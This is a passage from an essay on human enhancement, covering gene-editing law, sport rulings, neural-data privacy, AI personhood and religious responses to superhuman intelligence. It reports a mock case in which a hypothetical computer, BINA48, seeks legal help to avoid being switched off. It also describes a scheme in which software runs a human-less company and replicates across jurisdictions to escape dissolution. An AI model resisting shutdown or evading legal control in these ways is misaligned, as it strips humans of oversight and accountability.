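Another objection is biological. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, points out that any two people differ at about 3 million points in their DNA, while a person and a Neanderthal differ at roughly three times as many. She sets a generous threshold of 6 million differences for a new species and thinks enhancement is very unlikely to reach it. She guesses that the two groups would also have to stop having children together for perhaps a thousand years. Neanderthals and modern humans could still have children together after about 500,000 years apart. Someone editing genes could deliberately prevent interbreeding, for instance by changing how sperm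 and egg recognise each other, but parents would gain nothing from a child who was infertile with most of the population. Enhanced people would also vary, since one couple might ask for musical talent and another for strength. Kornienko concludes that only a totalitarian state with full control of reproduction could produce a separate species.

Kornienko is probably right about species, but Annas's fear doesn't depend on biology. The Spaniards conquered the Aztecs even though both belonged to the same species. Kornienko herself accepts that the public might wrongly see enhanced people as a different species. She notes that mathematicians and professional basketball players far exceed the average without forming supremacist movements, which offers some reassurance about the enhanced but doesn't show how a frightened majority would behave.

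The same history also counts against the treaty. If people can treat members of their own species as subhuman, keeping everyone in one species is a weak safeguard. In *Germline Engineering and Human Rights*, Charo goes further and denies that human rights depend on the genome, because human DNA keeps changing and many living people carry some Neanderthal DNA. She doesn't want to base dignity on abilities either, because an unconscious patient still has dignity. Her view leaves the foundation of human rights rather vague, but if that foundation isn't genetic, editing a gene can't remove it.

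### Rules on editing and choosing embryos

Europe already had a treaty much like the one Annas wanted. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, opened the Oviedo Convention for signature in 1997. Article 13 allows people to modify a human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genes of any descendants. The second condition gets most of the attention because it forbids parents to have a lethal mutation corrected in an embryo. But the first comes closer than most laws to banning enhancement itself, since it rules out genetic enhancement even for a consenting adult who will never have children.

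By November 2025, 31 countries had ratified the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Italy and the Netherlands had signed without ratifying. Britain, Germany and the United States had not signed, although Germany has its own criminal ban.

Because CRISPR made cutting DNA relatively cheap and easy, the Council's bioethics committee reviewed Article 13. It kept the ban on germline editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2023) then asked all member states for "a clear and total prohibition" on pregnancies from edited embryos. The Council's plan for 2026 to 2030 also includes strengthening the convention, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts new 'Strategic Plan for Human Rights'*.

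About 70 countries have laws against germline editing, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). Scientists have mostly supported these laws because the technique is dangerous. CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, which has caused large unintended changes in embryos, possibly including the loss of whole chromosomes. A newer method, base editing, changes one DNA letter at a time, and two recent studies used it on human embryos. Significant obstacles remain, but the safety argument will weaken if precision keeps improving. Legislators would then have to decide whether they object to germline editing itself or only to its risks.

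Japan's parliament passed a law against gene-edited "designer babies" on 17 July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Japan had already prohibited the practice, but doctors who placed an edited embryo in a womb faced no penalty. UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному* reports that penalties will apply from July 2027 and that basic research may continue under ministerial supervision. The bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai welcomed the law but warned that patients may travel to countries with weaker rules. He thought that better safety data or a change in ethical views could justify revisiting the ban.

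Using gene-edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), but the ban rests on a budget condition rather than a criminal law. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a condition to the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that forbids the agency even to acknowledge an application for a trial involving edited embryos. This blocks such trials because nobody can lawfully run one without the FDA. The condition expires unless Congress renews it, so American germline editing could lose its main legal obstacle in a budget deal, without a vote on whether edited babies are a good idea.

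Private laboratories may edit embryos that they don't implant. Origin Genomics, a New York company, is testing gene-editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos and on other cells. Its founder, Cathy Tie, told NPR that the company wants to prevent inherited diseases such as Huntington's. About 100 people in the field met in Berkeley, California, in June 2025, and Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports an unmistakable interest in engineering smarter and stronger people as well as healthier ones.

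The law on choosing embryos differs far more between countries than the law on editing them. American law leaves the choice almost entirely to clinics and parents. In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act lists the purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo, such as finding a gene that carries a significant risk of serious illness or disability. Predicted intelligence is not on the list. But the Act regulates clinics, not the calculation of scores from genetic data. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients were asking for their embryos' raw genetic data, to which data-protection law appears to entitle them, and sending it to an American company that ranks embryos by predicted IQ. A clinic can refuse to choose an embryo for its predicted IQ, but it will find it harder to refuse a patient who asks for a particular embryo without giving a reason.

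People who want to overturn such restrictions will probably claim a right to enhancement. Hopkins (2008), in *Is enhancement worthy of being a right?*, considers three grounds for such a right. The most common is autonomy, the freedom to do whatever doesn't harm others. Hopkins finds this ground weak because it would equally support a right to impair oneself or to stay drunk all the time. He prefers to argue that enhancement serves interests everyone recognises, such as life, health and knowledge, or that wanting more of these is part of human nature.

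These arguments are stronger for adults than for embryos. A parent's autonomy doesn't obviously extend to a child's genes, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so parents shouldn't close off too many of their later choices. But parents already shape their children in other ways, as Hughes pointed out. Charo takes a test from Feinberg, which is whether a choice expands or narrows a child's prospects. Giving a child a better memory would pass that test, but giving them a body built only for gymnastics might not.

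Charo also thinks past experience should ease people's fears. In the 1970s critics feared that prenatal testing would make life worse for children born with Down's syndrome, but families and schools came to accept them much more. Critics later predicted that parents would screen embryos for trivial reasons, and Charo wrote in 2018 that almost everyone used such tests for serious conditions. Her first example still holds, but companies have since started selling IQ rankings of embryos, which supports the critics' later prediction.

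### The runners on blades

The Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne has already ruled on whether an altered body gives an unfair advantage, in the cases of two runners with prosthetic legs. Neither man had set out to improve on a healthy body, but an enhanced athlete would raise the same question.

Oscar Pistorius, a South African who had both legs amputated below the knee as a baby, ran the 400 metres on carbon-fibre blades. In 2007 the international athletics federation banned devices with springs or similar parts that give the user an advantage over other athletes. Scientists in Cologne tested Pistorius for the federation and found that he used about 25% less energy than able-bodied runners at the same speed. The federation declared him ineligible in January 2008, and he appealed.

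The court ruled for Pistorius that May. It held that the federation had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the blades gave him a net advantage over the whole race, not just part of it. The Cologne tests measured him only while he was running in a straight line at full speed. They left out the start and the acceleration, when blades are probably a handicap. The court limited its decision to Pistorius and the model of blade he was using. He ran at the London Olympics in 2012.

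The federation then rewrote its rule so that the athlete had to prove there was no advantage. This is a heavy burden for one runner, since the tests are expensive and the science is disputed. Blake Leeper, an American born without lower legs, challenged the rule after finishing fifth in the 400 metres at the 2019 US championships. In October 2020 the court ruled that the new burden was unlawful because it discriminated against disabled athletes. Leeper still lost, because the federation persuaded the arbitrators that his blades made him several inches taller than he would have been with biological legs, and that this gave him an overall advantage.

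Leeper was born without lower legs, so the federation estimated how tall he would have been using a formula based on other parts of the body. Leeper, who is Black, objected that the researchers who built the formula had measured white and Asian people. The burden of proof therefore mattered a great deal for Pistorius but much less for Leeper, whose case depended on which hypothetical body the court compared him with.

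That comparison would be harder still for someone whose parents had edited an embryo. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta won Olympic gold medals in the 1960s with a rare inherited mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than other people, and he broke no rule. A child given the same mutation by editing would have had blood like his from the start. Anti-doping rules forbid athletes to use gene editing to improve their performance, but this athlete wouldn't have used anything. Officials could ban her for a decision her parents made before she was born, or they could let her compete and encourage other ambitious parents to edit their embryos too. The Pistorius and Leeper rulings suggest that the federation would at least have to prove its case, but they don't settle what would count as proof.

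Outside sport, the organisers of a competition mostly decide for themselves which enhancements to allow. In 2011 Duke University, in North Carolina, added the unauthorised use of prescription drugs to its definition of cheating, so a student who takes a friend's stimulant before an exam breaks the same code as one who copies. A similar rule for enhanced genes would make no sense, because a student can't choose to sit an exam without them.

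### Data from the brain

A device that improves someone's memory or attention has to record brain activity, and somebody will hold the recordings. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information derived from it. The first important test involved a cheap headset that Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought from Emotiv, an American company. He found that he couldn't export his own recordings without paying for a licence. Emotiv kept them in its cloud and said it could use them for research after removing his name.

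In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data. It held that a company needs specific consent to use a customer's brain data for research, and that accepting general terms of use doesn't count. It also told the health and customs authorities to check whether the headset complied with Chilean rules.

In the United States, legal protection for neural data comes from the states. Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in April 2024, California did so that September, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado makes companies ask for consent first, but its definition covers only data that somebody uses, or intends to use, to identify a person. California doesn't have that limit and includes signals from nerves outside the brain, but mostly lets customers restrict the use of their data only after a company has collected it. California also excludes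 anything a company infers from other information, so a firm that guesses a worker's mood from her eye movements and typing holds no neural data under that law, even though it may learn as much as a firm that uses a headset.

These laws suit a customer who can take the headset off. An enhanced person may have no useful way to withdraw consent, because her implant can't help her remember without processing her brain activity. Deleting Girardi's data did him very little harm, but deleting hers could remove part of her mind. She would need a right to keep the device working if she quarrelled with the company or the company failed.

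Something like this has already happened in medicine. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to regard it as part of herself. When the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. Property law treated the implant as equipment in a clinical trial. A court that took Chile's amendment seriously might treat it as part of a person, and might therefore see removing it without her free agreement as closer to assault than to repossession.

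### Can an employer ask for it?

The closest precedent for compulsory enhancement at work is probably vaccination, which Buchanan counts as an enhancement. In June 2021 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a lawsuit by 117 employees of Houston Methodist Hospital against its Covid vaccine requirement. The judge held that the hospital had not coerced them, because they could refuse and work somewhere else. By the same reasoning, a law firm could dismiss an associate who refused a memory implant. A court could distinguish the cases, since a vaccinated nurse protects her patients and an implant requires brain surgery, but it would need a legal rule that makes these differences relevant.

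American law gives some people grounds to refuse an enhancement their employer requires. Employers must accommodate sincere religious objections, and disabilities that make a requirement unsafe, unless doing so would cause the employer undue hardship. In Garreau's terms, a Natural who refuses an implant because of her faith has a legal claim, but one who just dislikes the idea doesn't. The Rest, who would accept the implant but can't pay for it, have no claim either, because American law doesn't generally ban discrimination against the poor.

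An unenhanced worker might claim that she was disabled. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with an impairment that substantially limits them, and the regulations compare them with most people in the general population. If most people had enhanced memories, an ordinary memory would count as limited. But she would still have to show that she had an impairment, which normally means a disorder, and her brain would be healthy even though it had become unusual. This is Wikler's worry about competence applied to employment, except that she would want the court to find her below the line because she would then get help.

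American law protects genes better than devices. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 generally forbids employers to ask for genetic information or use it in hiring. It protects edited and unedited people alike, so a bank couldn't demand a job applicant's embryo score or reject her for having a low one. The act doesn't cover implants or drugs, though some states offer limited protection. Wisconsin, for example, banned compulsory microchip implants in 2006. Three Square Market, a Wisconsin company, could still legally offer its staff hand implants in 2017 because they were voluntary. The chips would open doors and pay for snacks, and about 50 employees accepted them.

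An employer who wants enhanced staff may never need to require enhancement, because promoting whoever produces the most would push employees towards it. Discrimination law can sometimes prohibit a neutral policy that has unequal effects, but only when the people it harms share a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability, and being unenhanced isn't one. Enhanced people have no general protection either. A company could refuse to hire healthy people with implants because its customers found them unsettling, although it couldn't so easily reject a paralysed man who used the same device to type.

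Legislators could make enhancement status a protected characteristic, but that would go too far if it stopped employers from rewarding better work. A narrower rule would forbid employers to require or reward the procedure itself, while still letting them judge results. This would protect people from being ordered to have surgery, but not from the competitive pressure that McKibben expected, which comes from colleagues as much as from employers.

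### Uploads and AI systems

All the people in these disputes are human beings whose legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, is undisputed. At an International Bar Association conference in San Francisco in September 2003, the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argued a mock case for a client that lacked legal personhood. The client was BINA48, an imaginary customer-service computer that had learned its owner planned to switch it off and had emailed lawyers for help. Rothblatt asked for an injunction. A jury from the audience sided with the computer, but the mock judge set the verdict aside and left the question to the legislature.

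Rothblatt later argued in *Virtually Human* (2014) for the rights of "mindclones", conscious software copies of particular people. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such a copy is legally the person it was made from, a problem BINA48 didn't raise. Suppose a woman has her mind copied and then dies. If the copy is legally the same woman, she still owns her house, her children inherit nothing and her life insurer owes nothing. If the copy is somebody new, it has no more claim to the house than a stranger. If technicians start two copies, both will remember buying the house. Existing law avoids these problems by treating the death of the body as the end of the person. Legislators could keep that rule for property and still forbid anyone to delete or torture the copy, since it wouldn't have to be the same woman to be protected from cruelty.

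AI systems might get some of the benefits of personhood through company law. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, describes a method devised by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern. Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC), writes an operating agreement that makes the company do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resigns as its only member. If this works, the company continues with no human in charge and can own property, sign contracts, hire lawyers and set up more companies of the same kind. The software needn't be intelligent and could be just a few lines of code. It is far from certain that a court would accept this arrangement, because company law generally assumes that an LLC has members.

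Yampolskiy gives several reasons to fear such companies, many of them from another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki. A government can threaten a criminal manager with prison, but that threat doesn't deter software. If a court dissolves one company, copies in two other countries can continue. Forming a new one can take as little as an hour and $70. People could also use these companies to escape liability by giving the software a general goal, such as making money, and walking away before it breaks the law. If AI systems ever gained civil rights, they could copy themselves until human votes no longer mattered. Uploads could do the same, so a legislature that recognised them would probably have to limit either copying or voting.

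Several American states have already denied legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Idaho did so in 2022, in a one-sentence law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023, and Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Much of this legislation was meant to stop rivers from gaining legal personhood, as they had elsewhere after campaigns. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 is more clearly about AI. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from owning property, running companies or marrying.

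The best argument for these laws is that makers could avoid responsibility for harm their AI systems cause if the systems themselves could be the legal defendants. A maker might leave its system with few assets, so that victims who sued could recover little. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because it could shield manufacturers. Supporters of AI personhood answer that legislators could require insurance or a minimum fund, as they do for some risky businesses. But legislators could require the same of the manufacturer without creating a new legal person.

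The arguments against the bans are mostly about future AI systems, which might reason well enough to count as persons by Buchanan's standard, or be able to suffer. A law declaring them non-sentient wouldn't change that. But legal personhood has never tracked moral status closely. Companies have it though they feel nothing, for example, and enslaved people were denied it. A legislature can repeal a ban if the evidence changes, so the bans do limited harm for now, and their supporters should worry more about what the bans leave out.

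Idaho's law doesn't define artificial intelligence, so a court would have to decide whether it covers an upload of a dead Idahoan. Utah's law denies personhood to every living thing that isn't a human being, which could include Silver's GenRich if they were considered a new species. Neither law clearly covers Bayern's company, because the legal person is the LLC and the software only controls it. Yampolskiy thought legislators were unlikely to bar AI systems from personhood because they would have to rewrite company law in many jurisdictions. Idaho and Utah passed their bans without changing company law, so the loophole Bayern's company uses may still be open. A rule that every company must have a human being who is responsible for its actions would close it without anyone having to decide what the software is.

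## Would religions oppose superhuman intelligence?

Pope Leo XIV, like the legislators of Idaho and Utah, opposes legal personhood for AI. In October 2026 he told a group of scientists at the Vatican that granting it "risks obscuring human responsibility", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*. The experts who signed the open letter against "electronic persons" had made much the same argument, which doesn't depend on belief in God.

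The prediction that superhuman intelligence will set religious people against secular ones combines three claims: that religious doctrines conflict with the technology, that religious people object to it more than other people do, and that they will organise to fight it. The first claim could be true without the other two following. The Catholic Church, for example, has condemned contraception for generations, but most American Catholics have used it.

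### Would longer lives put churches out of business?

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge makes the boldest argument for a conflict of doctrine. In *The Transhuman Heresy* (2005), he argues that people want some things no human can give them, above all an escape from death, and so come to believe in supernatural beings who can. Priests gain status by dealing with those beings on everyone's behalf, and an established religion acts like a monopoly, suppressing magicians who offer the same goods. A technology that really kept people alive would be a much more dangerous competitor than a magician, so Bainbridge expected all but the most secularised religions to condemn it as sacrilege.

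Bainbridge tested the idea on 435 people. Each read seven short stories about someone with an ambitious plan and judged whether the plan was good. He varied the details at random. Some people read about Michael, a medical scientist with an incurable disease who wants doctors to freeze him until they can cure it, and others read about Mary, a healthy schoolteacher who wants to see the future. These details hardly affected people's judgments, but belief in God had more effect. The table gives the percentage of each group who called the plan good.

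| Plan | Certain that God exists | Not certain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording all one's experiences | 77% | 81% | 4 |
| Putting tiny robots in the blood to clean the arteries | 46% | 57% | 11 |
| Uploading one's personality through questionnaires | 22% | 34% | 12 |
| Cloning oneself | 5% | 19% | 14 |
| Having one's body frozen | 13% | 28% | 15 |
| Sending one's personality to a distant planet | 11% | 27% | 16 |
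| Scanning one's mind into a computer, destroying the brain | 10% | 28% | 18 |

Bainbridge recruited his respondents at a transhumanist conference, religious colleges and a secular university, and he warned that they were not a random sample. Recruiting from both extremes probably made the gap between believers and doubters wider than it would be among the general public. Even so, the doubters, who presumably included most of the transhumanists, approved of the plans only 39% of the time on average, compared with 26% for the firm believers.

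The pattern fits the competition theory only in part. Mind scanning and freezing offer the most direct escape from death, and the gaps between believers and others there are among the widest. But the believers liked cloning least of all, and cloning doesn't save anyone from dying, because a clone is a different person. When Bainbridge asked whether there should be a law against cloning people, 81% of the firm believers said yes, compared with 38% of the others, the widest gap in the study. Nearly half the believers approved of the robots in the arteries, which might help people live longer. They seem to have objected more to people taking over God's role as creator than to people living longer.

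Many of the respondents' comments support this reading. Several respondents accused the characters of playing God. Others thought the plans would fail because a computer might hold someone's memories but never the soul. A person who believes that has no reason to think uploading competes with heaven.

Religious orders have also founded many hospitals, which seems inconsistent with the idea that religion is a monopoly that profits from the fear of death. Bainbridge could answer that medicine only postpones death and that churches will object when somebody abolishes it, but then nobody can test the theory until that happens. People who never aged would still die in accidents, so they would have some use for a religion that promised an afterlife.

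Some religious writers treat transhumanism as a rival. In *The Religion of Transhumanism*, the Christian commentator Muehlenberg (2025) calls for resistance to the movement, describing it as a "counterfeit religion" and comparing it with Marxism, which also promised a heaven on earth.

### Is belief in the singularity a religion?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, sees the same resemblance without the hostility. He thinks that Moravec and Kurzweil took the structure of their forecasts, which he calls "Apocalyptic AI", from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) write that believers divide the world into mind and body and feel trapped in bodies that learn slowly and die. They expect a glorious new world of computation and hope to enter it by uploading their minds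 into machines. The order of events is also similar. In the Book of Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces it, and in Apocalyptic AI, technology brings a paradise on earth before machines replace biological life.

On this view, engineers who promise immortality may well quarrel with churches, but as religious rivals. Hugo de Garis would probably agree, since he describes building godlike machines as a scientist's religion.

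The transhumanist political theorist James Hughes traces these hopes back much further. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) begins with the Epic of Gilgamesh, in which a king seeks immortality and fails to find it. In one Buddhist text, a future Buddha will found a kingdom without war or want whose people live for 80,000 years. Hughes argues that Enlightenment thinkers kept such hopes but proposed to fulfil them with science. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), scientists on an imaginary island work to cure diseases, prolong life and create new species. The Marquis de Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin later thought people might eventually conquer death.

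Religious and technological hopes then developed side by side. In the 1830s the preacher John Darby taught that God would carry believers off into immortal bodies in the Rapture. In 1844 Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, announced that human beings could become gods. Hughes finds the same division into saved and lost among enthusiasts for the singularity, most of whom expect that they and other well-connected technologists will merge with the superintelligence. Kurzweil has joked about the resemblance and included a picture of himself as a street-corner prophet in one of his books.

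The resemblance is real, but it is better at explaining why these forecasts appeal to people than at showing whether they are accurate. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing could be right or wrong regardless of whether the resulting forecast resembles Revelation. Enthusiasts also point out that people would cause the singularity themselves, that nobody knows how it will turn out, and that it involves no revenge on unbelievers. The uncertainty matters most, because believers in Revelation are sure who wins, while Kokotajlo and Erdil argue over percentages.

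Whether transhumanism counts as a religion depends on the definition. Horváth and Lovász, in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, say it does, following the psychologist William James in defining religion as a set of experiences that shape a person's identity. That definition is broad enough to include some football supporters. Hopkins (2005), in *Transcending the Animal*, makes a comparison that is more useful for predicting which groups will come into conflict. He argues that religion and transhumanism both begin as reactions against an "animal account" of human life, a deflating description that many secular humanists accept. If he is right, a transhumanist could have more in common with a Christian than with a secular humanist who accepts death.

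### What the Vatican objects to

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that human intelligence involves a body, relationships with other people and a search for truth, and that AI is a product of this intelligence, not another form of it. It also warns against idolatry, saying that AI may be more tempting to worship than the idols in the Bible, which have mouths but can't speak, because AI at least appears to speak.

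A year later, the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, addressed transhumanism in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). The paper calls the quest for technological immortality "both naive and arrogant". The theologians fear that people who trust entirely in technology may replace the living God with a "virtual God" that promises to save them. They plainly see transhumanism as a rival, which is close to what Bainbridge predicted.

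Most of their other objections would make sense to an atheist. They think transhumanists start from resentment of human life as it is, and that the dream of perfecting individuals is elitist and could make ordinary people seem superfluous. Joy had the same worry when he read Kaczynski. The theologians are milder about enhancement itself than their language about immortality suggests. They welcome the health gains from biotechnology and ask for a balance between what is technically possible and what is humanly sensible.

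Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching called *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. It came out in May 2026, and he repeated several of its points to the scientists that October. In that speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he said that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from within what love or responsibility means. He added that people may guide, change or reject particular uses of AI, and that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. He objected to machines that people can't control, but he did not rule out machines cleverer than people.

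The pope also argued that justice now includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge, and that these technologies must not serve only a privileged few. Sharing the benefits would evidently satisfy this part of his complaint. On this point the religious conflict is also a conflict over wealth, and the Church sides with the people who own no shares. The encyclical leaves many specific questions to debate among experts, in a passage quoted by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

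The Church is much less flexible about embryos. *Dignitas Personae*, which the Vatican's doctrinal office published in 2008, rejects IVF itself, so a couple who follow Catholic teaching can't choose among IVF embryos even to avoid a fatal disease. The document also rejects genetic engineering for non-medical purposes, partly because it would encourage a eugenic mentality and let some people impose their will on others. Catholics who obey these teachings would be among Garreau's Naturals.

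But Catholic doctrine doesn't set Catholics against the children of parents who accept enhancement. When the Vatican condemned IVF in 1987, it added that every child must be welcomed as a gift. The theologians of 2026 likewise treat dignity as a gift from God that nobody earns or builds, so being cleverer can't give an enhanced person more of it than anyone else. This view avoids the dispute between Buchanan and McMahan over thresholds. It would reassure only those who share the belief, but the Church that teaches it has about 1.4 billion members.

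### Protestants, Muslims, Jews and Buddhists

Protestants have no single authority, and they disagree. In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. The signers expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but denied that it could ever have the same worth as a person. They praised medical AI as an expression of God's grace, but denied that anyone except Christ could finally abolish disease and death. Bainbridge would recognise that last claim, though it didn't lead the signers to oppose medical AI. In 2020 *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, an American journal by and for Christians in science, devoted an issue to transhumanism. One article embraced posthuman beings on theological grounds, and another asked whether the movement's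 vision was a tragic misadventure.

In 1998 the jurists of the Muslim World League's Islamic Fiqh Council, meeting in Mecca, allowed genetic engineering to prevent or treat disease but forbade using it to improve the human race. The Council of Europe, a secular organisation, had adopted nearly the same rule a year earlier in Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, so a Muslim doctor who refused to edit an embryo for intelligence would be obeying both.

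Jewish scholars had an old precedent for artificial people. In the Talmud, a rabbi named Rava makes a man and sends him to a colleague, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi decided that such a creature, a golem, could not count towards the ten people needed for public prayer, because Rava's colleague would not have destroyed it if it had been any use for this. Rabbi Daniel Nevins drew on this tradition in a 2019 ruling on AI for Conservative Judaism, one of the main American branches, and concluded that people remain responsible under Jewish law for what their machines do. The pope reached a similar view of responsibility from very different texts.

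The Dalai Lama has been less certain than Leo that machines will never feel anything. In conversations with scientists in 1987, later published as *Gentle Bridges*, he said he couldn't rule out that a stream of consciousness might one day enter a computer, if the computer became a suitable physical basis for it. Buddhists believe that consciousness passes from one life to another, and they have no creator whose plan a new kind of mind would violate. However, the Dalai Lama doesn't speak for all Buddhists.

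### Believers who want to be transhuman

Some believers see the technology as part of God's plan. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006 and independent of the Mormon church, is one of the largest transhumanist groups. Its members expect people to become immortal and godlike, as Joseph Smith taught, and think science may bring this about. In a 2006 document that Hughes quotes, they suggest that people may resurrect one another.

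These groups don't fit the theory that religion and transhumanism are enemies, and its proponents often leave them out. In *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology*, Cannon (2024) replies to a Christian critic of transhumanism and complains that the critic ignores Mormon and Christian transhumanism, as well as Terasem, a movement founded by Martine Rothblatt, the lawyer who argued BINA48's case.

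Religious transhumanists are a minority, though. Hughes reports that in a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, about two-thirds of respondents called themselves atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious. A third claimed some kind of religion or spirituality, including 8% who were Christian and 4% who were Buddhist. Nine in ten denied that God sets clear limits on what people should do. Hughes sees no fundamental obstacle to combining any faith with longer life and better minds, but he admits that far more religious people see transhumanism as contrary to their faith than as compatible with it. The Mormon group is probably better evidence that a religion can accept transhumanism than that most churches will.

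### Do religious people object more?

In 2016 the Pew Research Center asked 4,726 adults in the United States about three enhancements for healthy people: editing a baby's genes to reduce its risk of serious disease, a brain chip to improve concentration and thinking, and synthetic blood for greater strength and stamina. Pew measured religious commitment by how often people prayed and attended services and how important religion was to them. Among the most committed, roughly six in ten or more said that each enhancement would meddle with nature and cross a line. Most of the least committed thought each was no different from other ways people have tried to better themselves.

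So religious Americans object more, as Bainbridge found with a much less typical sample, but many secular people object too. In the same survey, 66% of all respondents said they would not want the brain chip themselves, and 69% were worried about it.

Opposition to the chips was still broad in a survey of 10,260 American adults that Pew published in 2022. Only 13% thought widespread use of brain chips for faster and more accurate thinking would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad, and the rest weren't sure. About 29% of American adults had no religious affiliation at the time. Even if everyone who approved of the chips had been unaffiliated, they would have made up less than half of that group, so most Americans without a religion did not think the chips would be good for society.

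Religious differences over gene editing seem clearest when the purpose is medical. In a 2018 Pew survey, 73% of the least religious Americans accepted gene editing to reduce a baby's lifetime risk of disease, compared with 46% of the most religious. There was much less disagreement about editing a baby to make it more intelligent, which 80% of all respondents said would take medical technology too far.

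Outside the United States the pattern can reverse. In a report published in 2020, Pew asked people in 20 countries about gene editing to make babies more intelligent, and in the typical country only 14% approved. India was the main exception, with 64% approving, although Indians are far more religious than the Europeans and Japanese who mostly disapproved. People's particular beliefs and their hopes for what technology will do for their country may matter more than how devout they are.

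These questions all concern enhanced people, and there is less evidence about superhuman machines. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in October 2025 in which 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. A campaigning group's poll deserves some suspicion, but Pew, which doesn't campaign, found in summer 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Given this level of concern, a politician who wanted to restrict AI would not need to rely on religious voters.

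### Who campaigned with whom

Religious groups were active on this issue in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump, whom many of their followers had supported. They wanted America to lead in AI that cures diseases, but warned against racing to build autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. AI researchers who worry about extinction had been asking for much the same thing, though few of them for religious reasons.

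In June 2025 the pope told parliamentary delegations from 68 countries that AI must serve people and must not diminish or replace them, according to 24.hu's *Leó pápa a mesterséges intelligencia veszélyeire figyelmezteti a politikusokat* (2025). The Vatican hosted a conference on AI the same month. tportal's *Papa Lav XIV. okupio tehnološke gigante pa ih upozorio* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, IBM and Palantir among the participants. The Church had been working with companies since 2020, when it launched the Rome Call, a set of ethical principles for AI that IBM and Microsoft signed. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh and Shinto representatives were among those who joined at a ceremony in Hiroshima in 2024. The principles have no legal force, so signing them required very little of the companies.

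Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, went further in October 2025. He signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signers did not have to share a theology, and they included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as the populist Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

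The Vatican has engaged with both AI's builders and its critics. Christopher Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic, was among the speakers when it presented the encyclical in May 2026. The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* calls his presence a novelty. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) thanked Olah and accepted his invitation to "walk together". In an August speech to a meeting of Catholic legislators, published by the Holy See (2026), the pope urged them to pass policies that support families and warned of economic models that make family life precarious.

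The October meeting at which he spoke against AI personhood was a joint event of the Future of Life Institute and the Vatican's academy for bioethics. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* quotes two participating scientists. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute, thought the Vatican could help steer AI onto "a better pro-human path". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a much graver warning than the pope, saying that leading developers themselves admit there is a good chance everyone will die if they succeed in building superhuman machines.

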